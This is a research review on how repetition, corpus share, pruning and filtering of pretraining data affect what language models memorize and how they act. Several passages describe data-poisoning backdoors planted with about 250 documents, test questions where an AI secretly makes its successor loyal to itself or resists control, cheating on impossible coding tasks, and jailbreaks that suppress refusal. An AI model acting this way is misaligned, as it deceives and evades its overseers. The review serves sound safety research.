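In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) held each text's exposure count fixed and varied the length of training. They inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions into a filtered web corpus, randomly assigning each text to appear between 0 and 256 times. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 500 billion tokens or a 100-billion-token subset, with the same insertions in both. The inserted text made up 0.08% of the shorter run and 0.016% of the longer one.

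When texts were repeated the same number of times, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less in the longer training run on nearly every test, so the exposure count alone doesn't determine what a model retains. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. Their comparison supports a role for corpus share, but proving that only share matters would require showing that models memorize texts with equal shares equally well, even when their counts differ.

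This comparison also works as a pruning experiment, because the shorter run is roughly what a developer would get by discarding four-fifths of the web pages at random, keeping every inserted text, and training once on the result. Rare text kept in this kind of pruning has a stronger effect on the model, even though the model is trained on it no more often.

A single exposure was hard to detect after the longer training run. The researchers tried to distinguish inserted texts from similar ones that the 8-billion-parameter model had never read, using the probabilities it gave their words. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best method scored between 0.55 and 0.58 for texts inserted once, depending on the type of text. It scored between 0.81 and 0.94 for texts inserted 16 times and was almost perfect for those inserted 64 times. In the shorter run, a single insertion raised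 accuracy on three of the test sets.

The timing of exposures also matters. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models, with the insertions appearing in only one half or one quarter of the run. When the insertions came in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized them. When they came in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model trained on the same insertions throughout the run. The number of exposures and their share of the corpus were the same in these runs, so neither can explain the difference.

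Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, tracked what happens after a single exposure to a passage. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a small 124-million-parameter model, on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. The runs were divided into eight sets of four, and those in each set were identical for the first 199 of 9,536 steps. At step 200, three runs in each set received different 194-token passages: one about a real person, one about an invented person, and one of random characters. The fourth received none.

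Fifty steps later, models that had read one of the two prose passages gave that passage's tokens about 4% more probability, on average, than models that had read the other. This held in all eight sets. At the end of training, the researchers detected no difference for either passage. For the invented person, the test would probably have detected the original effect if it had lasted. For the real person, the smallest effect the test could reliably detect was almost twice the original, so some of the effect may have survived.

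Receiving a passage did change a model's final weights. They differed from those of an otherwise identical model that never received it by 44% of the distance between models trained with different seeds. But the random characters moved the weights about as far as the prose did, so the size of the change doesn't show what the model read. The passage also came after only about 2% of training, and the model might have retained a later one.

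Models forget partly because of weight decay, a common technique that shrinks their weights slightly at every training step and so gradually erases old updates. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) hypothesizes that models forget examples at least as fast as this shrinkage. If so, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten what it learned in the first 40% of training unless the same content appeared again later. If five pages describing a custom are scattered at random through a training run like this, about two will fall in the first 40%. Repeated passes over a pruned corpus would counter this forgetting, because later passes renew what the model learned from earlier ones.

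### Repeated texts and reworded ones

The table above counts a repeated essay the same as a new essay on the same side. Wei and colleagues tested a similar question by training some models on exact copies of biographies and others on reworded versions. At high repetition counts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded biographies was better at supplying personal details when given only the name. If the same is true of norms, 100 different essays would teach a position better than 50 essays used twice each.

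Rewording didn't always help. A model trained on paraphrased multiple-choice questions and their answers still failed on the original questions. Models also had trouble inferring what a text implied. They memorized chat logs in which each user had a consistent persona, but when given a username and ten possible personas, they did little better than guessing. They were better at finding the username from the persona, with a best accuracy of 34%, compared with 10% by chance. A model might similarly memorize stories in which people follow a norm but not learn to state the norm.

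Repeating data also has limits. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) mixed a small specialized corpus into general text at a fixed share and found that the best number of repetitions changed with model size. For a 520-million-parameter model, repeating a mathematical and scientific corpus 8 times gave a lower loss than repeating it 16 times, and took less training. The best number of repetitions after pruning may therefore differ between a small test model and the final one.

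### Why a model may learn almost nothing below a threshold

In some experiments, models failed to learn facts even after thousands of exposures. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained 410-million-parameter models on web text mixed with 1.28 million invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. When the biographies made up 30% of the training text, the models could complete almost none of the facts, but at 40% they could complete 80% of them.

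Training for longer barely helped. A 70-million-parameter model still scored near zero after being trained about 3,000 times on each of 320,000 biographies, which made up 20% of the text. A 410-million-parameter model, trained on the larger set at the same share, scored near zero after about 200 exposures to each biography.

Gu and colleagues explain this by treating a model's capacity, meaning the amount of information it can store, as a limited budget. A well-trained model spends the budget wherever it most reduces the average loss. Suppose a fact comes up with frequency *f* in the training text. Spending one more bit of capacity on it lowers the average loss by *f*. Suppose also that the loss on ordinary text falls with capacity *M* as *AM*^(−*α*), where *A* and *α* are constants. Then spending the bit on ordinary text lowers the loss by *αAM*^(−*α*−1). When the facts take up only a small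 part of the training text, the model stores one only if

*f* > *αAM*^(−*α*−1).

Below this threshold, the model gains more by improving slightly at ordinary text than by learning the facts, however long it trains. All the biographies in the main experiment were equally frequent, so they crossed the threshold together, which is why accuracy jumped. Larger models have a lower threshold because they have already learned the most useful patterns in ordinary text, so using more capacity there helps them less. The researchers found that the threshold falls with model size with an exponent of 1.15, close to the 1.28 the theory predicts. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

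The theory also implies that a model can learn more facts from a smaller set. If a developer removes half the biographies but keeps the biographies' total share of the training text the same, each remaining biography appears twice as often and may cross the threshold. Gu and colleagues confirmed this with 410-million-parameter models that had scored near zero on the full set. When they kept a random quarter of the biographies, the models learned 23.5% of the original facts, nearly everything that remained. Keeping half gave 37.5%, and keeping 56% gave 39.8%. But when they kept 62.5%, each biography again appeared too rarely, and accuracy fell to near zero.

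Real biographies from Wikipedia gave a similar result. Keeping only half of the biographies let a partly trained 410-million-parameter model learn four times as many facts. Adding very short versions, with just a name, birth date and occupation, raised the number of facts learned by up to 20 times without increasing the biographies' share of the text. Ye and colleagues also found that choosing which facts to keep let a 110-million-parameter model memorize 1.3 times as many as ordinary training did. That was as many as a model more than ten times its size memorized when trained on the whole dataset.

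These gains are in the total number of facts the model learns. The model learns nothing about a person whose biography the developer removed, and a community whose custom is gone from the corpus doesn't benefit when the model learns other customs better. Dropping part of a rare dataset also helps only if the developer uses the freed space for the rest of that dataset. Ordinary pruning spreads that space across the whole remaining corpus.

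The threshold for a real norm is hard to locate. The biographies were about 100 tokens long, so each came up roughly once every 430 million tokens at the 30% share, where the models failed, and once every 320 million at 40%, where they mostly succeeded. In a run of 5.9 trillion tokens, five pages about a local custom would come up once every 1.2 trillion, or about 3,000 times less often. Extending the measured trend that far suggests that a model would need hundreds of billions of parameters to learn the custom, and that losing half of the exposures would raise the required size by about 80%. This is only a rough guess, because it extends the trend across about a thousandfold range of model sizes, and because the theory assumes enough training for capacity to be the only limit, which five readings would not provide.

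Models may also have more capacity than older estimates suggest. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that some earlier studies underestimated capacity because they trained models too briefly and tried too few training settings. It finds that the number of facts a model can memorize grows exponentially with the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent each token). If large models have capacity to spare, a model that fails to learn a rare norm may have seen examples of it too few times, or too far apart.

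Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested the effect of these gaps. They added examples of an artificial task to an ordinary pretraining corpus and trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. In one experiment, they kept the number of examples and their share of the corpus the same, but delivered them either steadily or in bunches up to 100 training steps apart. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long ones made the models learn the task less well.

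In small models, updates from other text erased what the model had learned from one group of exposures before the next. Larger models retained more and could build on it. Huang and colleagues attribute this to larger models having already learned common patterns better, so that ordinary text changes their weights less and disturbs less of what they learned from rare text. Corpus share could matter partly for this reason, since text with a smaller share appears at longer intervals.

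### When a fixed number of documents is enough

Research on sabotage of training data suggests instead that the number of exposures matters more than their share of the corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents intended to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data.

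Models of every size tested learned the behaviour from 250 documents, but the researchers saw no success with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so their share fell more than twentyfold while the effect stayed about the same.

In that comparison, the larger models also trained on more text. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have cancelled out the effect of dilution. To check, Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The results were again similar, so model size can't be the whole explanation, although this test covered only a fourfold range of dilution. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, increasing the number of unrelated examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

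In another test, the researchers trained models to switch from English to German after a certain phrase. The behaviour slowly weakened when they continued training without any planted documents. A fixed number of exposures may therefore be enough if they are spread through training, but not if they all come early.

### How both results can hold

No one seems to have tested directly why dilution weakened memorization in Wei and colleagues' experiment but hardly affected the behaviour that Souly and colleagues planted, so the following explanations are conjectures.

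A distinctive pattern may resist dilution partly because no other text contradicts it. If a phrase appears only in the planted documents, nothing in the rest of the corpus would teach the model to continue it differently, so adding more ordinary text would do little to undo what the model learned. This can't be the full explanation, because Wei and colleagues inserted biographies of invented people, which the rest of the corpus presumably never contradicted, and dilution still weakened the model's memory of the inserted text.

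The lessons also differ in how much the model has to store. All 250 planted documents teach one simple response to one phrase, whereas a biography contains several arbitrary details, including an email address and a long random identifier, that the model has to store separately. Gu and colleagues' reasoning implies that a rare lesson is still worth learning if it takes very little capacity and removes a lot of loss.

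The measurements may also explain part of the difference, because a test may not detect a modest weakening in something a model has learned thoroughly. In the longer run by Wei and colleagues, detection was already almost perfect at 64 repetitions, so the test could hardly have shown any benefit from a higher share. The planted behaviour may likewise have been strong enough at 250 documents to hide some of the effect of dilution.

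If contrary text matters, the number of exposures would matter more for some norms and the share of the corpus for others. A question about the valley's bereavement custom that names the valley gives the model a distinctive cue, and little other text conflicts with the answer. The number of exposures might then matter most, although five pages is far fewer than the 100 documents that failed in the sabotage experiment.

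The river pilots' rule against rewards is different, because most other text about rescues conflicts with it. If a question mentions the pilots' guild, the model may recall the notice that states the rule. If the question asks only whether a rescuer may accept a reward, the rule's share of the text about rescues probably matters more than the number of exposures. *Predictable Confabulations* cites earlier work on a similar effect in factual recall, in which common knowledge keeps a model from retrieving rarer related facts.

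A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give each answer in proportion to its share within the topic. In the worked example, it would take the minority side 10% of the time without pruning, 20% after deduplication and 3.7% after difficulty pruning, however long it trained. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) uses such frequency matching as a baseline for models trained on contradictory answers to the same problems. It notes that real models tend to prefer the correct answer, and suggests that errors are harder to learn when nothing in the problem predicts which error will appear. A consistent set of false answers would not have that disadvantage.

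By analogy, a minority position might influence a model more than its share within the topic suggests if it follows from a clear principle, and less if it is a set of unrelated exceptions. Real opinion is also rarely split as clearly as nine to one. An experiment could test these ideas by adding to the corpus a fixed number of texts that state an invented rule, then separately varying the amount of unrelated text and the number of texts that contradict the rule.

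## Removing text about conduct: what happened to behaviour

The third premise is that a model's dispositions depend on value-relevant text in its corpus, and the fourth is that the resulting differences survive post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* reports the closest controlled test of both. The researchers removed text about artificial intelligence from a pretraining corpus, then measured how the trained models chose to act when told they were an AI.

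### How the experiment worked

The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For the filtered model, they dropped every document that matched a blocklist. The blocklist covered any document containing certain terms, including the names of AI companies, technical terms such as "large language models", and fictional machines such as HAL 9000. It also covered documents that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a negative word, such as "robot" and "dangerous". This filtering removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data.

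To keep the training runs equally long, the researchers replaced the removed text with random repeats of the remaining documents. The filtered model was therefore pretrained on about 453.5 billion distinct tokens, each used 1.1 times on average, as would happen if a developer pruned a corpus and then repeated some of what was left.

The researchers wanted the blocklist to miss as little as possible, so they tuned it on 529 labelled documents until it caught all 230 that showed AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people. As a result, it also removed a lot of ordinary technical writing about machine learning. The filtered model's training data lost neutral and favourable text about AI along with the hostile text.

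Two more models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training tokens. One model's documents describe an AI behaving well in a high-stakes situation and explain why it rejected the alternative, while the other's describe the AI behaving badly.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI must design its successor and can make it either loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The second choice is "misaligned", meaning it serves the AI's own ends against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published material on AI safety. The researchers generated about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles. They generated none for the other 1,503, from a textbook, so those questions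 test whether a lesson carries over to new situations.

### Results before post-training

The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 45% of the article questions and 40% of the textbook questions, compared with 31% and 22% for the filtered model. After post-training, the two models did about equally well on standard tests of ability, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the difference.

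Ignorance about AI doesn't explain it well either. A model that guessed because it didn't know how an AI behaves would choose the misaligned action half the time, and filtering moved the model further from 50%. The filtered model may have relied instead on the much larger body of text about how people ought to behave, but the researchers didn't trace which documents the answers came from.

Adding bad examples had a smaller effect than removing the natural text. The bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the article questions and left it at 40% on the textbook questions. Adding good examples lowered the rates to 9% and 6%, respectively.

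The researchers conclude that adding good examples matters more than removing bad ones. But they wrote the good examples to match the test, which favours those examples in the comparison. When they added fiction during midtraining, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the models chose the misaligned action much more often than models given the matched documents. Much of the text in the stories is plot and scenery, and their situations are very different from those in the test.

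Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found a similar advantage for adding text. They trained four 1.7-billion-parameter base models on 600 billion tokens. One was trained only on text rated safe. The other three were also trained on sample refusals and harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger, either from the start or after 20% or 60% of training. With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. None of these models was trained on ordinary unfiltered text, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing the harmful text helped or hurt.

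These results suggest that whether pruning improves or worsens conduct depends on what is removed. The blocklist removed both good and bad depictions of AI, and conduct improved, perhaps because bad depictions were more common in the natural text. Removing text on a subject could make conduct worse if most of that text sets a good example.

### Results after identical post-training

The researchers then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same preference training. After this post-training, they asked the article questions with no role description, with the instruction "You are an AI assistant", and with an instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices on these questions. "Late" means during midtraining only, and "last" means during an extra billion tokens of training after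 midtraining.

| Model | Base | No role | AI assistant | Helpful, honest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 30.8 | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Good examples, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| Good examples, late | 6.0 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 13.8 |
| Good examples, last | 0.9 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 9.4 |
| Filtered, good examples throughout | 4.2 | 15.6 | 10.6 | 7.3 |
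| Bad examples, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| Bad examples, late | 67.2 | 44.6 | 46.8 | 42.3 |
| Bad examples, last | 73.5 | 45.7 | 47.5 | 42.6 |

The effect of filtering shrank after post-training but didn't disappear. The gap between the unfiltered and filtered models fell from 14 points to 4 with no role assigned, and to 10 when the instruction called the model an AI assistant, the wording closest to that used for the base models. On the textbook questions, the gap fell from 18 points to 5 and 13 in the same two conditions. Filtering also made little difference to models trained on good examples throughout.

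The model trained on bad examples throughout was an exception, because the effect did not persist. It was worse than the unfiltered model before post-training and better afterwards. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training. However, this model had already improved sharply at the start of midtraining, while it was still being trained on bad examples, and they have no clear explanation for that.

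The timing results suggest that a developer could restore a lost norm late in training with relatively few examples. The "last" version used 500 million tokens of good examples, a tenth of the amount used when examples were spread throughout pretraining, and did almost as well after post-training. But the results also show that a base model's score can be a poor predictor of the finished assistant's. Before post-training, the "late" and "last" versions both did better than the version with examples throughout. Afterwards they both did worse, and the "late" version's rate with no role had risen from 6% to 24%.

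All these figures come from one training run per condition. Repeating a question in eight formats shows how much the wording matters, but not how much two runs with different seeds would differ. Chance could account for a gap of 4 points, and perhaps for some larger ones. In addition, the unfiltered model's pretraining came from an earlier project. Choosing between two described actions is also much simpler than acting over a long task, and models of this size can't handle long tasks well enough to be tested on them.

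### Whether stronger post-training would erase the difference

One reason to doubt the fourth premise is that this post-training hardly addressed the behaviour in the test. Its safety examples were mostly about refusing to help people do harm, while the test questions were about deception, power-seeking and resisting control. With the "AI assistant" instruction, post-training improved the unfiltered model by less than 4 points. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily.

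Another developer's finished model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, was given the same questions. With the "AI assistant" instruction, it chose the misaligned action 14% of the time, close to the 12% for the model that read good examples throughout. Its developers used much of the same post-training data, but they also used reinforcement learning and a much larger and different pretraining corpus. The comparison can't show which of these helped, but it does show that a model can get a low rate without millions of documents written for the test.

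OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test on a more capable model, a pretrained one about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, a second on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

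On the original two-option questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the first experiment. On the conversation tests, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones usually scored about the same, and both did as well as or better than the copy trained on neither. On the agent tests, which included opportunities to cheat on impossible coding tasks, all three had similar average scores. Scores on nearly all the conversation tests improved during reinforcement learning, regardless of which documents the model had been trained on.

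The results from OpenAI count against a broad version of the third premise as well as the fourth. Text about conduct may change how a model answers questions that resemble the text but have little effect on what it does elsewhere. However, the researchers added the documents, about 340 million tokens, after pretraining and removed nothing. Their test therefore partly replicates the experiment with late examples, but it does not test the effect of filtering at this scale.

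Pretraining can also have effects that show up only after post-training. When Minder and colleagues added moral reflections from the start of pretraining, the 3-billion-parameter base model chose a risky action in moral dilemmas only 2.8 points less often than the unmodified one. After both models received the same post-training, the gap was 18.2 points. The larger gap depended on post-training with example answers written from the same values and in the same first-person voice as the reflections. With ordinary answers, most of the advantage in the dilemmas disappeared. A comparison of pruned and unpruned base models could therefore miss a difference that appears only after certain kinds of post-training.

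Increasing the share of safety examples in post-training from none to 60% hardly changed that advantage. The models with early reflections also kept their lead after further training on chemistry, although every model got worse. None of these experiments included reinforcement learning, so they don't resolve the objection based on the more capable model.

### Whether models revert to what they learned in pretraining

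*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that further training makes a model drift back towards its pretrained tendencies, which it calls elasticity. If so, differences in the pretraining corpus would matter even when post-training seems to have removed their effects. The paper's theory treats a model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. On this theory, a model with limited capacity compresses several datasets best by favouring the largest.

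Let *D*₁ be the pretraining data, *D*₂ the much smaller post-training data and *D*₃ a still smaller dataset that someone adds later. As *D*₃ grows, the model gets worse at compressing both of the others. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rates at which it gets worse at each, then, up to a constant factor,

*r*₂/*r*₁ ≈ |*D*₁|/|*D*₂|.

*Alignment Pretraining* trained its models on 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion during supervised fine-tuning, a ratio of nearly 140. The theory implies that a little extra training would damage what such a model learned in fine-tuning far more than what it learned in pretraining.

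The derivation assumes that the model fits all three datasets together, so it ignores their order. In practice, post-training comes after pretraining, and Wei and colleagues found that models remember text from the end of a run much better than text from the beginning. The derivation also depends on an assumption about how probability is distributed within each dataset, which Ji and colleagues call the theory's main limitation.

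They tested the idea in two ways. First, they saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones, and later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones. Training later snapshots on earlier snapshots' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721). This fits the theory, but the earlier snapshots' answers may just have been easier to predict.

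In the second test, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. Models that had seen more good examples started out better, got worse faster and ended up worse. Their higher starting point might explain the faster decline, but not why they ended up worse. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Because the later examples taught bad behaviour directly, the experiment can't cleanly separate a return to old tendencies from the learning of new ones.

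*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether harmless training would make its finished models revert to the behaviour of the base models. After another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the rates of misaligned choices stayed near their levels at the end of post-training. Elasticity may appear only when further training pushes in the opposite direction, which ordinary training on code doesn't do.

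A difference in pretraining could also stay hidden until someone trains a model to misbehave. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a test in an artificial world, in which experimenters varied how much of the pretraining data showed an undesired variant of each task. They then trained all the models on the desired variant, and afterwards on the undesired variant of a narrow task. When that task was hard, the undesired behaviour spread further to other tasks in models that had seen more of it in pretraining. The ratio of this spread to the change on the hard task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. However, the good examples in *Alignment Pretraining*, which used natural language, did not protect models from this kind of spread.

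### From removing a subject to pruning

The filtering result supports the third premise for one subject, since removing text about AI changed how a model said an AI would act. But text about AI is common on the web, and the blocklist removed nearly all of it. Pruning would usually remove only some of the text on a subject, and a rare norm might appear on only a few pages to begin with. Even the smallest effective set of good examples had 500 million tokens, or roughly 700,000 documents. The experiment therefore shows that conduct can depend on pretraining text, but not that it depends on the long tail.

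Ordinary pruning might have only a small effect. Suppose a pruner halved the share of text about AI, and the effect were proportional to the amount removed. Misaligned choices would then fall by roughly 7 to 9 points in the base model and by about 2 to 7 points after post-training. With one run per condition, researchers would struggle to distinguish a drop near 2 points from chance. The effect might not be proportional, though, and halving the text would change nothing if the model learned equally well from half as much.

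Removing text by subject also doesn't always change conduct. At 1.7 billion parameters, Minder and colleagues' filtered model chose the option that fitted their written values 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. At 3 billion, the filtered and unfiltered models both ranked learning and creativity as the most important values in moral dilemmas, and privacy and freedom as the least important.

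Mistakes by the classifier that rated documents as harmful may be part of the reason. When a stronger model rechecked 975 of the documents rated most harmful, it judged only 2.7% to be severe and 61% to be benign, including safety data sheets and pages of source code, so most of the removed text may have had little to do with conduct. The blocklist for AI also made many mistakes, but it did remove text on the subject of the test. The effect may depend more on how closely the removed text matches the test situation than on how much text is removed.

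Removing documents about a subject still leaves fragments of it in documents about other things. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to stop models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine. After they removed medical documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. When they instead hid individual medical words and phrases in every document, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. A model might likewise still learn a norm from passing mentions after every document about that norm has been removed.

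In those experiments, filtering had a larger effect on bigger models, but this is evidence about knowledge and may not hold for dispositions. Rathi and Radford also found that later training could teach the filtered models to refuse medical questions, so a model can learn how to respond to a subject it knows little about.

None of these experiments removed text because it was duplicated, too easy or too hard to predict, or unnecessary to a coreset, so they can't show whether those methods would remove enough of the relevant text to change conduct. But a direct test now looks more affordable than the estimate for a 32-billion-parameter model suggested. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining* cost about $35,000 to train from scratch, including post-training. At that price, the same four versions with three seeds each would cost at most about $420,000.

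## Refusals and the removal of bad examples

*Alignment Pretraining* tested what a model would do as an AI making its own choices. Assistants more often face the simpler decision of whether to do what a user asks. Refusing a harmful request involves recognising that it is harmful and declining by default. Removing bad text from a corpus could weaken a model's ability to recognise harmful requests while leaving its default of declining them in place, and an ordinary test of refusals might not reveal the change.

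### Recognising harm and declining

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found separate representations of harmfulness and refusal inside trained assistants. While a model processes a prompt, it represents each token with a list of numbers, called activations. The activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model then wrongly refused or complied. The activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after fixed markers that end the user's turn, clustered by whether the model would refuse.

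Researchers can steer a model by adding a direction to its activations. A direction is the difference between the average activations for two kinds of request. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, researchers steered models that were judging whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction usually left the answer at no, although it makes a model refuse harmless requests. The paper also reports that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) also describes the two directions as separable.

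### Refusals before post-training

Models seem to learn to recognize harmful requests largely during pretraining. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that an activation direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in assistants separates them similarly in the corresponding base models. The paper concluded that post-training uses a signal that already exists. It also stated that base models do not refuse harmful requests.

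Base models often refuse harmful requests. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models with between 0.5 billion and 9 billion parameters, and counted the answers that began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the assistants built from them refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models' refusals were already selective.

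However, a base model's refusal rate depends heavily on the prompt. A commenter on the post reported that the deduplicated Pythia model with 12 billion parameters refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". It refused every request when an introduction described a helpful and polite AI assistant, though in many cases it only replied that it did not understand. A base model predicts how the character in the text would respond, while post-training makes one character the default. Another commenter pointed out that a base model would probably predict less scrupulous replies from a henchman than from an assistant.

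That default still varies between released models. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found large differences in how often they refuse, with Mistral-7B-Instruct complying with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. The developers have not published their post-training data, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from post-training and how much from pretraining data.

### Chatbot refusals in web text

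Base models might have learned to refuse from chatbot conversations that people posted online after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Two of the three models that Kissane and colleagues tested, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, date from after the release, and many of their refusals read like an assistant's. The third, LLaMA 1, was trained on web pages collected before the release. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt sentences. Removing the refusal direction from the activations stopped the two newer base models from refusing, but not LLaMA 1.

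Chatbot text may therefore have shaped how newer base models refuse, but a model can learn to refuse without it. The evidence is indirect because the newer models differ in other ways. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its corpus, and Qwen 1.5's corpus may have included text written by other models.

Deduplication probably removes only a small share of such refusals, because a stock refusal is short and the text around it varies. It would remove extra copies of reposted transcripts but keep the same sentence where it appears in thousands of different conversations.

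The Pythia result comes closest to a measurement, since that model refused some requests after training on deduplicated text. But the comment gives no figure for the version trained on the original Pile, and the Pile is older than ChatGPT, so it can't contain ChatGPT's refusals. A commenter searched the Pile for the wording of one of the model's refusals and found no examples, so the model may have put it together from other text about people declining to help. If so, removing copies of a stock sentence would not necessarily remove the behaviour. Anyone with a recent crawl could measure directly how much deduplication reduces refusal phrases by counting them before and after each step.

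### Removing toxic text

Most evidence on how bad examples affect recognition comes from experiments with toxic text, which is a narrower category than harmful requests. In the earliest large test, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on filtered versions of C4 and the Pile. They scored documents with Perspective, a classifier for insults, threats and profanity, and removed those above or below a chosen score. They measured how often each model continued a prompt with toxic text, and how well it identified toxic text after fine-tuning on that task. The table shows the average percentage change from a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

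| Corpus and filter | Data kept (%) | Toxic output | Identifying toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, lightest filter | 99.1 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| Pile, moderate filter | 80.7 | −26.7 | −1.6 |
| Pile, strictest filter | 60.1 | −31.1 | −2.7 |
| C4, lightest filter | 97.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| C4, least toxic text removed | 92.2 | +15.6 | +1.4 |

Strict filtering made the model's output much less toxic but made the model slightly worse at recognising toxicity. The lightest filter on C4 also reduced recognition, without making output any less toxic, although a change that small could be due to chance. Fine-tuning on labelled examples of toxicity did not close the gap in recognition, which suggests that a weakness from pretraining can persist after fine-tuning on the task it affects.

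Having less training text probably did not cause the decline. When Longpre and colleagues used a quality filter to remove more than half of C4, the model got better at identifying toxicity. It also produced more toxic text, which fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that quality filters can raise the share of toxic sentences in a corpus.

### Adding toxic text

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training a model on more toxic text makes it easier to correct afterwards. The researchers trained one-billion-parameter models on a constant amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, to make up between 0% and 25% of the corpus. They trained two models with different seeds at each level.

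They then applied several remedies and used Perspective to rate the models' continuations of two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more toxic output.

| Remedy | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
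| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained with 4chan text was initially more toxic than the model trained without it, but less toxic after every method of reducing toxicity. The advantage was small after supervised fine-tuning and large after preference training. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model. With weak steering, the two predicted ordinary text about equally well. The benefit for steering began to shrink when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

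The proposed explanation concerns how a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Some concepts have to share directions, so steering one also disturbs others. The paper measures a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and that of any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over all *j* ≠ *i*,

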